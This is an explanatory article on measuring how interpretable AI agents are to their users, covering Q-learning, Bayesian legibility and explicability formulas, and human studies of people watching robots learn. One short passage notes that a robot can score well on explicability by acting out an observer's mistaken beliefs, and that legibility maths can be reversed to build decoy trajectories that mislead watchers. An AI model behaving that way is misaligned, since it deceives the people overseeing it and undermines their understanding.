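# Measuring how interpretable AI agents are to their users

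## What does it mean for an AI agent to be interpretable to its users?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses a series of actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a chess program, a robot that tidies a kitchen, and a language model that books a trip. Researchers call an agent "interpretable" either when its internal design is simple enough for a person to read, or when the people who watch or use it understand it well enough to accurately predict its behaviour, explain that behaviour, or correct the agent when it goes wrong. The second sense is called user-centred interpretability. Researchers can work out the size of a design from the code alone, but to find out whether users understand an agent, they need an experiment with people, or at least a theory of what people will infer. Most of the evidence comes from robots and from agents that learn by trial and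 error, though newer studies include agents built on language models.

### A robot that learns without seeming to

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) simulated a cleaning robot on an 8×8 grid with two patches of dirt, some vases and an exit. The robot earns 0.5 points for cleaning a patch and 1 point for reaching the exit, and loses 1 point for breaking a vase.

That scoring rule is the robot's reward function. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step the agent is in a state, picks an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The robot's state is its square plus a record of which patches it has cleaned, and its actions are moves to neighbouring squares. An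 agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training aims to find a policy that collects the largest total reward over time, which is called the return.

The cleaner uses a method called Q-learning. For every state s and action a it stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. After each move it corrects the estimate:

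Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ (0.95 in the simulation) makes later rewards count for slightly less, and the learning rate α (0.1) scales each correction. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the value estimated from the agent's latest step and the value it expected.

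Suppose every estimate starts at zero. The first time the robot reaches the exit by chance, the error is 1 and the estimate for its last move rises from 0 to 0.1. The estimate for the move before that stays at zero until a later attempt, when the robot steps onto the square beside the exit again. The error is then 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and the estimate rises to 0.0095. Value spreads back from the exit towards the start over many attempts, and until it gets there, the robot's opening moves still look aimless.

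The simulation followed this pattern. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens tracked the average absolute error over five steps and found high peaks within the first 2,400 steps, before any visible rise in the rate at which the robot collected reward. A large error shows only that the estimates are changing. It became clear that they were improving later, when the reward rate climbed and levelled off at around step 2,500. Someone reading the log could therefore have detected learning before it was visible in the robot's behaviour. Real viewers can miss learning too. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of robots in training, and one viewer wrote, "I see no evidence of learning here".

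A person who watches an agent and draws conclusions about it is an observer, whether or not they also use or teach it. The observer forms a mental model of the agent. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, follow the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird in defining a mental model as an internal representation of some external reality, which people construct to understand and reason about it. A mental model can be useful even when it is incomplete, but it can also be wrong in ways that matter. For example, a teacher who wrongly thinks the cleaner has learned nothing might tell it to try something else and interrupt its progress. An explanation is information about the causes of an agent's behaviour that a designer supplies to try to improve the observer's mental model.

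### A property of the design or a relation to a person

The cleaning robot's policy fits in a table of 1,024 numbers, one for each of four possible moves in each of 256 states (64 squares times four combinations of clean and dirty patches). Anyone with the table can find the robot's preferred move in a given state by choosing the largest of four numbers. An architecture-based measure, which a researcher computes from the agent's design without asking anyone, would rate this robot as very readable. Yet people who watch such a robot can misjudge it badly. They don't have the table, but it would be of limited help because it gives the preferred move for each state, and they want to know whether the robot is making progress.

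Researchers who hold the relational view think that interpretability depends on the person as well as the system's design. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as the degree to which someone gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and in whatever the system discloses about its workings. It lists six roles that person might have: creator, operator, decision-maker, person affected by the decision, person whose data went into training, and examiner. In one of its examples, a judge consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will be dangerous if released on bail. The judge needs to make a good decision, the defendant may want grounds to challenge it, and a lawyer on appeal has to scrutinise it afterwards. An explanation that serves one of them may be useless to another. Interests can also conflict, as when a lender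 worries that a highly interpretable loan model would let applicants game it.

In *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues (2020) write I_A(X) for the interpretability of an object X to an observer A. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it is high when A can attach a meaning to X with little mental effort. Other people usually can't observe this number directly, but Ciatto and colleagues think they don't need to, because it is used only for ranking. I_A(X) > I_A(Y) means that A finds X easier to interpret than Y, though another observer may rank them the other way. Explaining X then means producing some X′ with I_A(X′) > I_A(X). However, the framework also counts an explanation as clear when interpretability rises by more than some threshold, and checking this would require measuring the size of the rise, which a ranking alone does not provide.

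*Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 COINE workshop paper by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, comes closer to a usable measurement. They call interpretability "inherently relational" and make it depend on whether an agent's users have the knowledge to form an appropriate understanding of its behaviour. They define an observation as interpretable to the extent that it reduces the observer's uncertainty about something or improves the observer's predictions of it. Researchers could ask people to predict the cleaner's next move before and after watching ten runs, and take the improvement as the score. An engineer who already knew the policy would score zero, having nothing left to learn. This score measures what observers gain from watching, so researchers who also want to measure how well they understand the agent need to report how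 accurate the observers' predictions were afterwards.

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, use "explainability" and "interpretability" in almost the opposite way to Tomsett and colleagues. They define explainability as the user's ability to understand the agent's logic, and reserve "interpretability" and "transparency" for descriptions of the logic itself. Tomsett and colleagues use "explainability" for how well the system can account for its outputs, and "interpretability" for what people understand from that account.

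Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Rosenfeld and Richardson also account for the user, through what they call explicitness, which is how readily the intended user understands a representation of the agent's logic. They acknowledge that explicitness is hard to quantify because it varies with the user's expertise. The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent can be called interpretable before a person has tried to understand it. Rosenfeld and Richardson's usage allows this, while on the relational view the claim is incomplete until it specifies a person and a task.

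### Simulatability and the three levels of evaluation

One popular criterion, simulatability, belongs partly to both camps. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thought human limits were tight enough that it could vary by only several orders of magnitude.

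A large model can take little time to work through for a single case. For example, a decision tree of yes-or-no questions with 1,024 endpoints may need only ten questions to reach an output. Lipton therefore allowed for two versions of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation behind a single output. Under either version, a deep enough tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so the type of model doesn't guarantee transparency.

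Later work has approached simulatability both with and without test subjects. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) secures it for standard decision trees by limiting their depth, without testing anyone. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) uses a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about the output of a mathematical formula, and takes the share of correct answers as the score. It also reports that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability, and that an earlier study had scored how far people's estimates fell from a model's actual output. The survey score measures how well particular people answered questions that someone else chose, while a depth limit is a guess about what people can simulate.

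*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts interpretability evaluations into three levels by how close they are to real use.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the system's explanations, and the researcher checks whether they do it better. An important baseline is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task.
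- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay volunteers can stand in for scarce experts. In forward simulation, volunteers see an input and an explanation and have to give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation they see the output as well, and have to say what change would produce a different one.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses some formal property as a proxy, such as sparsity, and compares or optimises models on it.

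Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxies for interpretability most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, but also accepted their use when a method was immature or human experiments would be unethical. If nobody has checked that people can follow decision trees of depth five better than trees of depth nine, a low depth shows little more than that the tree is small.

The scheme is still in use. Kim was also the lead author of the 2025 paper on language models, which proposes that a model should help its user understand it over the course of a conversation. Kim and colleagues concede that this method does not readily allow functionally-grounded evaluation, because the user's replies are part of it.

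### What changes when the system is an agent

Lipton dealt mainly with supervised learning, in which a model, such as a photograph classifier, learns from labelled examples to give an output for each input. Agents differ from classifiers because they act over time. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. A person might use an explanation to predict each next action and still miss what the agent is doing overall. Users may want to know what the agent will do next, what it is trying to achieve over the next few actions, or what its final goal is. The second of these is hard to test because Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for determining an agent's "true" sub-goal. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers along similar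 lines, by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy.

An agent's decisions also often have no labelled right answer to compare with. A photograph in a training set comes with a label such as "cat", so an observer can check whether the classifier got it right. The cleaner has only its rewards, and the biggest may arrive many moves after the decision that led to it. Going right and then down may bring the same return as going down and then right, in which case neither first move is the only correct one. The robot in the simulation also started out making about one move in ten at random, to explore, so an observer who looks for a purpose behind every move will sometimes see one where there is none. Experimenters can get round the missing labels by scoring people's answers against the action the agent took or the reward function used to train it.

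People also want to know many different things about an agent. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. Of these, 21.4% were about details of how the robot carried out the task, 12.6% about its capabilities, and 10.7% about assessments of its performance. People rated questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure its actions are correct as the most important. Why-questions, the focus of most research into explainable robots, came second to last. Novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done. The participants were reacting to clips of about half a minute and had been told to think of questions, so owners of real robots might ask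 other things. Even so, a test of whether people can predict the next action would cover only a small part of what they asked about.

### Understanding, trust, liking and faithfulness

A user's trust in an agent is a poor measure of how well they understand it. A householder may trust a cleaning robot because it has not broken a vase in months, without any idea of how it works. Someone who understands the robot well may trust it less because they have noticed a corner where it will break one. Lipton observed that if trust meant only confidence in good performance, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose.

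Gyevnar and Towers complain that studies of explainable reinforcement learning often leave people out, and that those which include them tend to ask how comprehensible or preferable an explanation seemed. These self-report measures record people's opinions. Objective measures score what people do, such as the share of an agent's actions they predict correctly. Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels don't separate the two kinds of measure, because their human-grounded tests include one that asks people which of two explanations they prefer. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, also cite a study in which detailed explanations from language models inflated users' confidence in the answers.

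Faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the agent, and does not depend on the user. Rosenfeld and Richardson define it as the degree to which the logic in an explanation resembles the logic of the algorithm. They distinguish it from justification, which argues that a decision is right but may have no connection to how the agent reached it. Ciatto and colleagues also distinguish fidelity from clarity. Their fidelity compares how the original model and its simpler substitute perform on the same data, which is a weaker requirement because two models can perform alike while working quite differently.

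An unfaithful explanation can leave people confident in a mistaken mental model. In Lipton's example, one model played a game while a second learned to imitate explanations that human players had given. The second model's explanations could sound plausible without describing the first model's decisions at all.

Faithful explanations can also mislead. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens propose showing teachers the averaged temporal-difference error as a signal of the robot's "Aha!" moments. The signal comes directly from the learning rule, so its faithfulness is hard to dispute. But the calculation drops the sign of the error, so a broken vase can produce as large a spike as a welcome surprise, and a teacher might mistake the spike for a sign of delight. Their simulation involved no teachers, and they leave the question of how people would read the signal to future experiments.

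## How can interpretability be calculated from an observer's beliefs?

Designers who want to know how people will read an agent's behaviour can run an experiment. They can also describe an observer mathematically and calculate what that observer would conclude. The usual mathematical observer starts with several hypotheses about the agent, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as the agent acts. The revision follows Bayes' rule, under which the belief in a hypothesis M after seeing behaviour x is

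P(M | x) = P(x | M) P(M) / Σ P(x | M′) P(M′)

P(M) is the prior, the observer's belief in M before the agent acts. P(x | M) is the likelihood, the probability that the agent would behave this way if M were true. Dividing by the sum over every hypothesis M′ under consideration makes the revised beliefs add up to 1.

### Legible and predictable motion

In robotics, this approach goes back to *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), which distinguishes two inferences people make about a partner they are working with. An observer who sees a robot's hand start to move across a table infers which object it is reaching for, while one who already knows the object infers the path the hand will take. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer would expect given the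 goal. In the notation of *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), legible motion maximises P(goal | motion) and predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal).

The two can conflict. If two bottles stand side by side, people expect a reach for the right-hand one to be straight, but for most of its length a straight reach could also be heading for the left-hand one. A reach that swings out to the right looks odd but shows early which bottle is the target.

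Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer expects efficient motion. Each trajectory ξ has a cost C[ξ], such as its length, and its predictability score is exp(−C[ξ]), which shrinks exponentially as the cost rises. Suppose the hand started at S and has got as far as Q. The observer's belief that it is heading for goal G is then

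P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest route from Q to G. The fraction compares the cheapest trip to G that includes the path so far with the cheapest trip from the start. For instance, suppose either bottle is 8 units from the start, and the hand has travelled 3 units to a point 7 units from the right bottle and 9 from the left. The trip to the right bottle will be 2 units longer than necessary, and a trip to the left one would be 4 units longer. If the observer began with no preference, the belief in the right bottle is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), or about 0.88.

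The legibility score averages the belief in the true goal G* over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is usually T − t, where T is the total duration, so early certainty counts for more. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses this formula with path length as the cost.

Dragan and Srinivasa had a computer search for the trajectory with the highest score, and it produced exaggerated movements without being programmed to exaggerate. But in their two-goal example, the score kept rising as the path bent further away from the wrong goal, even when the detour became absurd. They tested the effect on 297 people, who watched a dot move and stopped the video when they thought they knew its goal. Raising the limit on the trajectory's cost made the motion more legible up to a limit of 40, but a limit of 320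 brought no further gain. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the 320 version were less confident than those who saw the 40 version, and believed more strongly that the dot was going to neither goal.

The formula could not represent that belief because it divided all the probability between the two goals. To address this, Dragan and Srinivasa capped the cost of the trajectory. They acknowledged that the cap keeps the robot away from cases where the model of the observer fails but does not fix the model.

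### Explicability and the hypothesis of "something else"

Researchers in automated planning use a third measure. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines explicability as how closely a plan matches what the observer expects when the goal is known. In one of its examples, a robot avoids the direct route because its protruding arm might hit a wall, and an observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable. The paper calls a plan predictable if it reduces ambiguity about which plan the agent is following, and legible if it reduces ambiguity about the agent's goal. An explicable plan can still be unpredictable. If two equally short routes lead to the goal, either would look sensible, and the observer can't tell which one the robot will take.

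These measures were based on incompatible assumptions. Work on legibility assumed that the observer was considering several goals, including the true one, while work on explicability and predictability assumed a single hypothesis. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues put all three measures into one framework in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), and developed it further in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2021). Their observer holds a set of models of the agent, each covering its abilities, costs, goals and starting point. The set also includes M₀, which represents the possibility that the agent fits none of the other models. M₀ gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random, and the observer normally starts out thinking M₀ is less likely than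 the other models.

If x is the behaviour so far, the three scores are proportional to the following quantities.

- Explicability is 1 − P(M₀ | x), the total belief in all the models the observer already had in mind.
- Legibility is P(θ = its true value | x), where θ is some feature of the agent, usually its goal. It adds up the belief in every model, other than M₀, that has this feature right.
- Predictability is P(y | x), where y is what the agent will in fact do next. It equals Σ P(y | x, M) P(M | x), summed over all the models including M₀. (Both papers print the prior P(M) in this sum, but an observer who has already watched x should use the updated belief.)

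Explicability doesn't depend on whether the observer's beliefs are true, so a robot can keep its score high by acting out a manager's mistaken idea of what it is for. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. Legibility and predictability compare the observer's conclusion with the truth, so they are closer to what user-centred interpretability requires. A designer can also reverse the calculation to mislead people. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) includes a trajectory that heads for a decoy before curving towards its real goal.

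The older definitions are special cases. Giving M₀ a prior of zero yields Dragan's version of legibility. If the observer considers only M₀ and one other model, and thinks the probability of a plan is proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the plan's cost, then explicability depends on how much more the agent's plan costs than the best plan. β describes how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer lower-cost plans. As β grows without limit, only the best plans remain possible. At β = 0, all plans are equally likely, so the model is the same as M₀.

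Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an office robot that can move down, left or right but never revisits a square. Its manager thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail. One roundabout route takes the robot to a square from which it can no longer reach the mail. Under the older formula, this route is strong evidence for coffee, but with M₀ included, the manager may conclude that the robot is doing something else or has broken down. Another route starts with five odd steps that leave only one way to continue. The rest of that route is highly predictable, but the route is neither explicable nor legible.

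### A worked example

In this invented example, a robot is heading for goal A. The observer assigns a prior probability of 0.45 to goal A, 0.45 to goal B and 0.10 to "something else". The robot can take a direct step or a detour. The direct step has probability 0.6 if the goal is A, 0.4 if it is B and 0.25 if it is something else. The detour has probabilities of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.25 for the same three cases.

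For the direct step, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.27, 0.18 and 0.025, which add up to 0.475, so the belief in A after that step is 0.27 / 0.475, or 0.57. For the detour, the products are 0.135, 0.0225 and 0.025, which add up to 0.1825, so the belief in A becomes 0.135 / 0.1825, or 0.74.

| | Direct step | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the step before it happens (predictability) | 0.475 | 0.18 |
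| Belief in A afterwards (legibility) | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Belief in B afterwards | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Belief in "something else" afterwards | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Belief in A or B afterwards (explicability) | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The detour is more legible than the direct step, but less predictable and less explicable. It is unlikely even if the goal is A, but six times less likely if the goal is B, so seeing it moves the observer towards A. Predictability here means how well the observer can predict the first step, because they have seen nothing yet. An observer who already knew the goal was A would also find the direct step more predictable, with a probability of 0.6 compared with 0.3 for the detour.

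Suppose the robot takes a bizarre step that has probability 0.01 under A, 0.0001 under B and 0.25 under "something else". An observer who considers only A and B becomes 99% sure of A, because the step is 100 times more likely under A than under B. An observer who also considers "something else" becomes 85% sure of that and only 15% sure of A. For this reason, Sreedharan and colleagues hold that inexplicable plans are also illegible.

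### Testing the unified account on people

Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) tested three consequences of the framework on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw maps of the office robot's route.

The first prediction was that a strange route becomes more surprising when the map offers more good alternatives, because the robot has passed up more of them. People compared two nearly identical maps and rated their surprise from 0 to 10. The average was 8.23 for the map with more alternatives and 7.59 for the other (p = 0.04). These averages include only 22 of the 34 usable responses, those from people who said they had expected a straight line. This made the comparison cleaner but excluded 12 people whose expectations might have differed from those of the assumed observer.

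The framework also implies that a route should be about equally explicable whether it fits one goal or two. With the chosen priors, the calculated explicability scores were 0.9903 for a route that fitted only coffee and 0.9912 for one that fitted both coffee and mail. The 31 people who rated the first route reported an average surprise of 1.87 on a seven-point scale, and the 32 who rated the second reported 2.22. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.4), which agrees with the prediction, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

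To test the link between explicability and legibility, Sreedharan and colleagues told people that the robot might have other tasks, and added a plant and a trash bin to the map. One group saw a roundabout route that ruled out the mail, which would be strong evidence for coffee under older formulas. Of the 30 people in this group, 27 answered that the robot was after neither coffee nor mail. Another group saw a more ordinary route, and 28 of 31 correctly chose coffee. This is the clearest of the three results. But everyone who saw the roundabout route had also been given the hint about other tasks, so we don't know how often people would have thought of "something else" unprompted.

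All three tests compare people's reactions to two maps. None checked whether a calculated belief of, say, 0.74 matches the confidence of real people.

### Understanding as a distance between two models

The same machinery can help an agent decide what to tell its user. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) measure understanding as the distance between two models. One, P_R, contains the robot's actual beliefs, goal and plan. The other, P_R^H, is the robot's estimate of what the user expects of it. They use cross-entropy as the distance. When the robot has one definite plan π and one definite set of beliefs and goals b, it comes to

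H = −log P_R^H(π, b)

The distance is zero when the user is certain of the truth, and it grows as the user assigns the truth a lower probability. In the constructed example, where only the goal is uncertain, the distance starts at 1.15 bits. It falls to 0.81 after the direct step and to 0.43 after the detour. In this simple case, the distance is just legibility on a logarithmic scale.

The information gain of a statement is how much it reduces the distance. To choose what to say, the robot lists every combination of, for example, two actions from its plan, calculates the gain of each, and announces the one with the largest gain. If the user thinks four plans are equally likely, the distance is 2 bits. If all four plans include the corridor but only the true plan uses the bottom door, announcing "I will go to the corridor" gains nothing, while announcing "I will exit from the bottom door"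 gains the full 2 bits.

Persiani and Hellström tried this on ten people, who each worked through 12 scenarios with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. After each sentence about its plan, participants chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know. When the robot announced the most informative actions first, 85% of guesses were correct after 20% of the plan, or about two sentences. Participants needed half the plan to do as well when the robot read it out backwards, and almost all of it when the robot started from the beginning.

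The goal was to pick up objects and leave by a door, so the informative order nearly gave people the answer. The experiment supports the advice to mention distinctive actions first. It is weaker evidence that the distance tracks a person's understanding, because the test covered only the goal and the robot never measured what its users believed.

In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, Persiani and Hellström apply the idea to reinforcement learning. They take an agent that has already learned a value Q(s, a) for each action, as the cleaning robot did, and add a bonus for actions that would help an observer identify its policy:

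Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P_R^H(true policy | s, a)

The number α sets how much legibility matters. It was tested in a simulated tunnel with patches of four colours, where the agent earned reward from only one colour. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased the observer's average belief in the true policy from 0.30 to 0.48, while the agent's share of the available reward fell from 0.80 to 0.76. A blind guess among the four policies would give a belief of 0.25. At α = 5 the belief rose only to 0.51, and the chance of getting through the tunnel without hitting an obstacle dropped from 0.99 to 0.87. No people took part, and the simulated observer used the agent's own Q-values, so the gain shows that the agent became easier to read for an observer that already knew how it valued every action.

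### Real people and the assumed observer

A legibility score depends on the assumed observer, so it can be wrong even when every calculation is correct. Suppose the robot in the constructed example broke down yesterday, so the observer now gives "something else" a prior of 0.40 and each goal 0.30. The observer's belief in A becomes 0.45 after the direct step and 0.44 after the detour. The detour is no longer the more legible choice, although the robot's goal and two possible moves are the same.

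Dragan and Srinivasa encountered this problem in an experiment with 432 people. The experiment used a dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot called HERB, each reaching for one of two objects. For each character, they prepared one path that the formulas rated as more predictable and one that the formulas rated as more legible. People who watched the legible paths tended to identify the goal sooner. They averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing. However, the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in the scores.

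The predictability formula worked for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formula was based on the assumption that everyone expected a direct reach.

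Comparing scores with human judgments takes many experiments if every pair of formulas needs a new one. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, calculated that ten formulas would need 45. They proposed collecting one set of movements that none of the formulas had generated, showing people part of each movement, and recording the share who guess the goal correctly. Researchers can then check how closely any formula's ranking of the movements matches the ranking from people. Wallkotter and colleagues tested ten formulas this way on two robot-arm tasks and found that the viewing angle affected how legible a movement was. Dragan's score doesn't account for where the observer stands, so it rates a movement the same for someone in front of the robot and someone beside it.

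Another response is to learn the observer model from data. *SLOT-V* (2022) does this, and notes that the earlier approaches it reviews all relied on hand-designed models. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) suggests that a learned model will need several features. In 7,435 episodes, 120 people supervised a robot arm and could correct it. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion, including legibility, better predicted whether and when people would intervene than a model that used only path efficiency. Removing efficiency made the larger model worse, so people seem to care about efficiency, but they also respond to other things.

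The hypotheses in the formula also have to match what the observer wants to know. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes a study in which 45 people repeatedly walked past a robot in a hallway. They moved more smoothly, and found the encounter less demanding, when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination. Someone walking towards a robot has little use for knowing which end of the hallway it is going to. In a second study with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot didn't consistently reflect the benefit.

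Goyal and colleagues represent an observer's inattention with a number, λ. Raising λ flattens the observer's beliefs, until every intention seems about equally likely. This improves on assuming that observers are perfectly rational, an assumption Chakraborti and colleagues found in almost all the work they reviewed. However, it still assumes that distracted people make the same inference as attentive ones, only with less certainty.

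Most of these formulas also cover only a single encounter. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that for legibility and predictability, the beliefs from one encounter can serve as the priors for the next. This is reasonable for lasting features, such as the robot's abilities, but less so for goals, since a robot that fetched coffee yesterday may be fetching mail today. Explicability is harder to extend, because a strange route is less surprising the second time. By then the observer may have thought of an explanation, which M₀ doesn't specify. People's idea of efficient motion can also change with experience. Dragan and Srinivasa mention early results in which people became familiar with how a robot moved, though less so when it moved unnaturally.

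## What do people infer when they watch an agent learn?

The mathematical observers of the previous section choose among hypotheses that a designer has written, such as "coffee" and "mail", but real viewers have to come up with their own. This is especially hard when the agent is still learning, because its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next and many of its moves don't yet serve any goal. In the two experiments of *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert and colleagues showed people videos of agents in training and asked what they thought was going on inside the agents.

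### Watching without teaching

Earlier researchers had mostly studied this question indirectly, by having people teach an agent through rewards or corrections and inferring the teachers' thinking from their feedback. In a short first report on their experiments, Hilpert and colleagues objected that teachers expect the agent to react to their signals, which can bias their interpretation of its behaviour. Teaching also changes the agent, so two teachers who start with different ideas will give different feedback and soon be watching different behaviour, which makes their interpretations hard to compare.

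People can easily believe an agent is responding to their teaching when it isn't. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train a virtual dog to follow a path to a house. They had programmed the dog's progress in advance, so the feedback had no effect. Yet none of the 37 people included in the analysis rated the dog "not responsive at all", and all of them rated their own training above the middle of the scale. The mistake was natural because the instructions said they were training the dog, and the dog did improve.

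Hilpert and colleagues removed the feedback. Their participants imagined themselves as teachers but could only watch videos, so everyone who saw a given video saw the same behaviour. The drawback is that viewers couldn't test their ideas, whereas a teacher who suspects that a robot hasn't noticed the vases can put one in its way.

### Nine people and a frozen lake

In the first experiment, Hilpert and colleagues interviewed nine people, five of them students with some exposure to reinforcement learning. The participants watched an agent learn FrozenLake, a simple game in which an elf must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The agent used Q-learning, the same table-based method as the cleaning robot. Participants said what they were thinking as they watched, and the interviewers asked them what they thought was happening in the agent's "brain" and why it behaved as it did.

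The transcripts yielded 264 separate statements. Hilpert and colleagues grouped them by meaning, repeating the process three times, and found four main themes.

- **Goals** (23 statements) covered what the agent was trying to achieve, as in "It is trying to avoid the ice".
- **Knowledge** (36) covered what it had found out about the task or its surroundings. One viewer said that the agent knew which tiles to avoid "because he memorized it".
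- **Decision making** (50) covered how it chose its moves. In one viewer's account, the agent "thinks whether he can take the third one", meaning the third row.
- **Learning mechanisms** (18) covered how experience changed it, as in "it is just mapping certain actions to certain states".

The four most common themes make up 127 statements, or 48% of the total. The rest included remarks about the agent's eyesight and feelings, descriptions of the scene, and general comments on its progress. Hilpert and colleagues pooled the answers to keep them anonymous, so we can't tell how many people raised each theme. A few talkative viewers could have supplied most of the 50 statements about decision making.

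Some participants watched two full-length videos, while others watched the same material cut into six clips. Those who saw clips made about three times as many statements. With nine participants, some of this difference could be due to how talkative each person was, and the breaks between clips may have given people more chances to speak. The result was still a good reason to use clips in the next experiment.

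### Two robots and 34 viewers

Hilpert and colleagues preregistered the larger, online experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They recruited 35 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded one for inattentive answers. The remaining 34 were aged 19 to 65.

Each person watched two robots. One was the cleaning robot, again trained by Q-learning. The other was a robot arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to within a patient's reach. The arm learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can handle continuous movements because it uses neural networks instead of a table. Hilpert and colleagues worried that the elf and the word "brain" had encouraged people to describe the first agent as a person, so they drew the cleaner as a plain cone and reworded the questions.

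Hilpert and colleagues saved versions of each robot at regular intervals during training, filmed them at work, and cut each film into an early, a middle and a late clip. After each of the six clips, participants answered 11 pairs of questions, each an open question and a rating. The analysis of the themes uses 816 open answers, one per theme from each person for each clip (34 people × 6 clips × 4 themes). Many answers contained more than one idea, so the researchers split the answers into 1,105 statements. Within each theme they found four subclusters, one of which consisted of statements that the robot lacked what the theme described.

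| Theme | What viewers attributed to the robot | What some viewers said it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task; performing it well, for example quickly or accurately; learning about its surroundings | Any goal |
| Knowledge | What the task required; how to carry it out; what its surroundings were like | Enough knowledge |
| Decision making | Undirected trial and error; choices based on experience; choices based on expected outcomes | Any decisions |
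| Learning mechanisms | Exploring; feedback, including practice and repetition; reasoning | Any learning |

The mix of statements changed as the robots improved. Participants often said of the early clips that the robot lacked knowledge or that its goal was to learn about its surroundings, but they almost never said this of the late clips. They also rated how relevant each theme was to the robot's learning. The average relevance rating was significantly above the neutral rating of 4 at all three stages and tended to rise over time.

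This experiment is weak evidence that the four themes are the ones people naturally use, because the questions already included them. Someone who has to say what a robot's goals are will talk about goals, and may well then rate goals as relevant. Participants could reject the premise, and a few did, but they had little opportunity to show that they thought in other terms. The subclusters and the changes over time are more informative, because the questions didn't determine them.

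Before watching the videos, participants read instructions that included a simple introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of each robot's objectives and rewards. They may therefore have been repeating what they had read when they said that the cleaner wanted to "find the exit" or that a robot learned through "positive and negative feedback".

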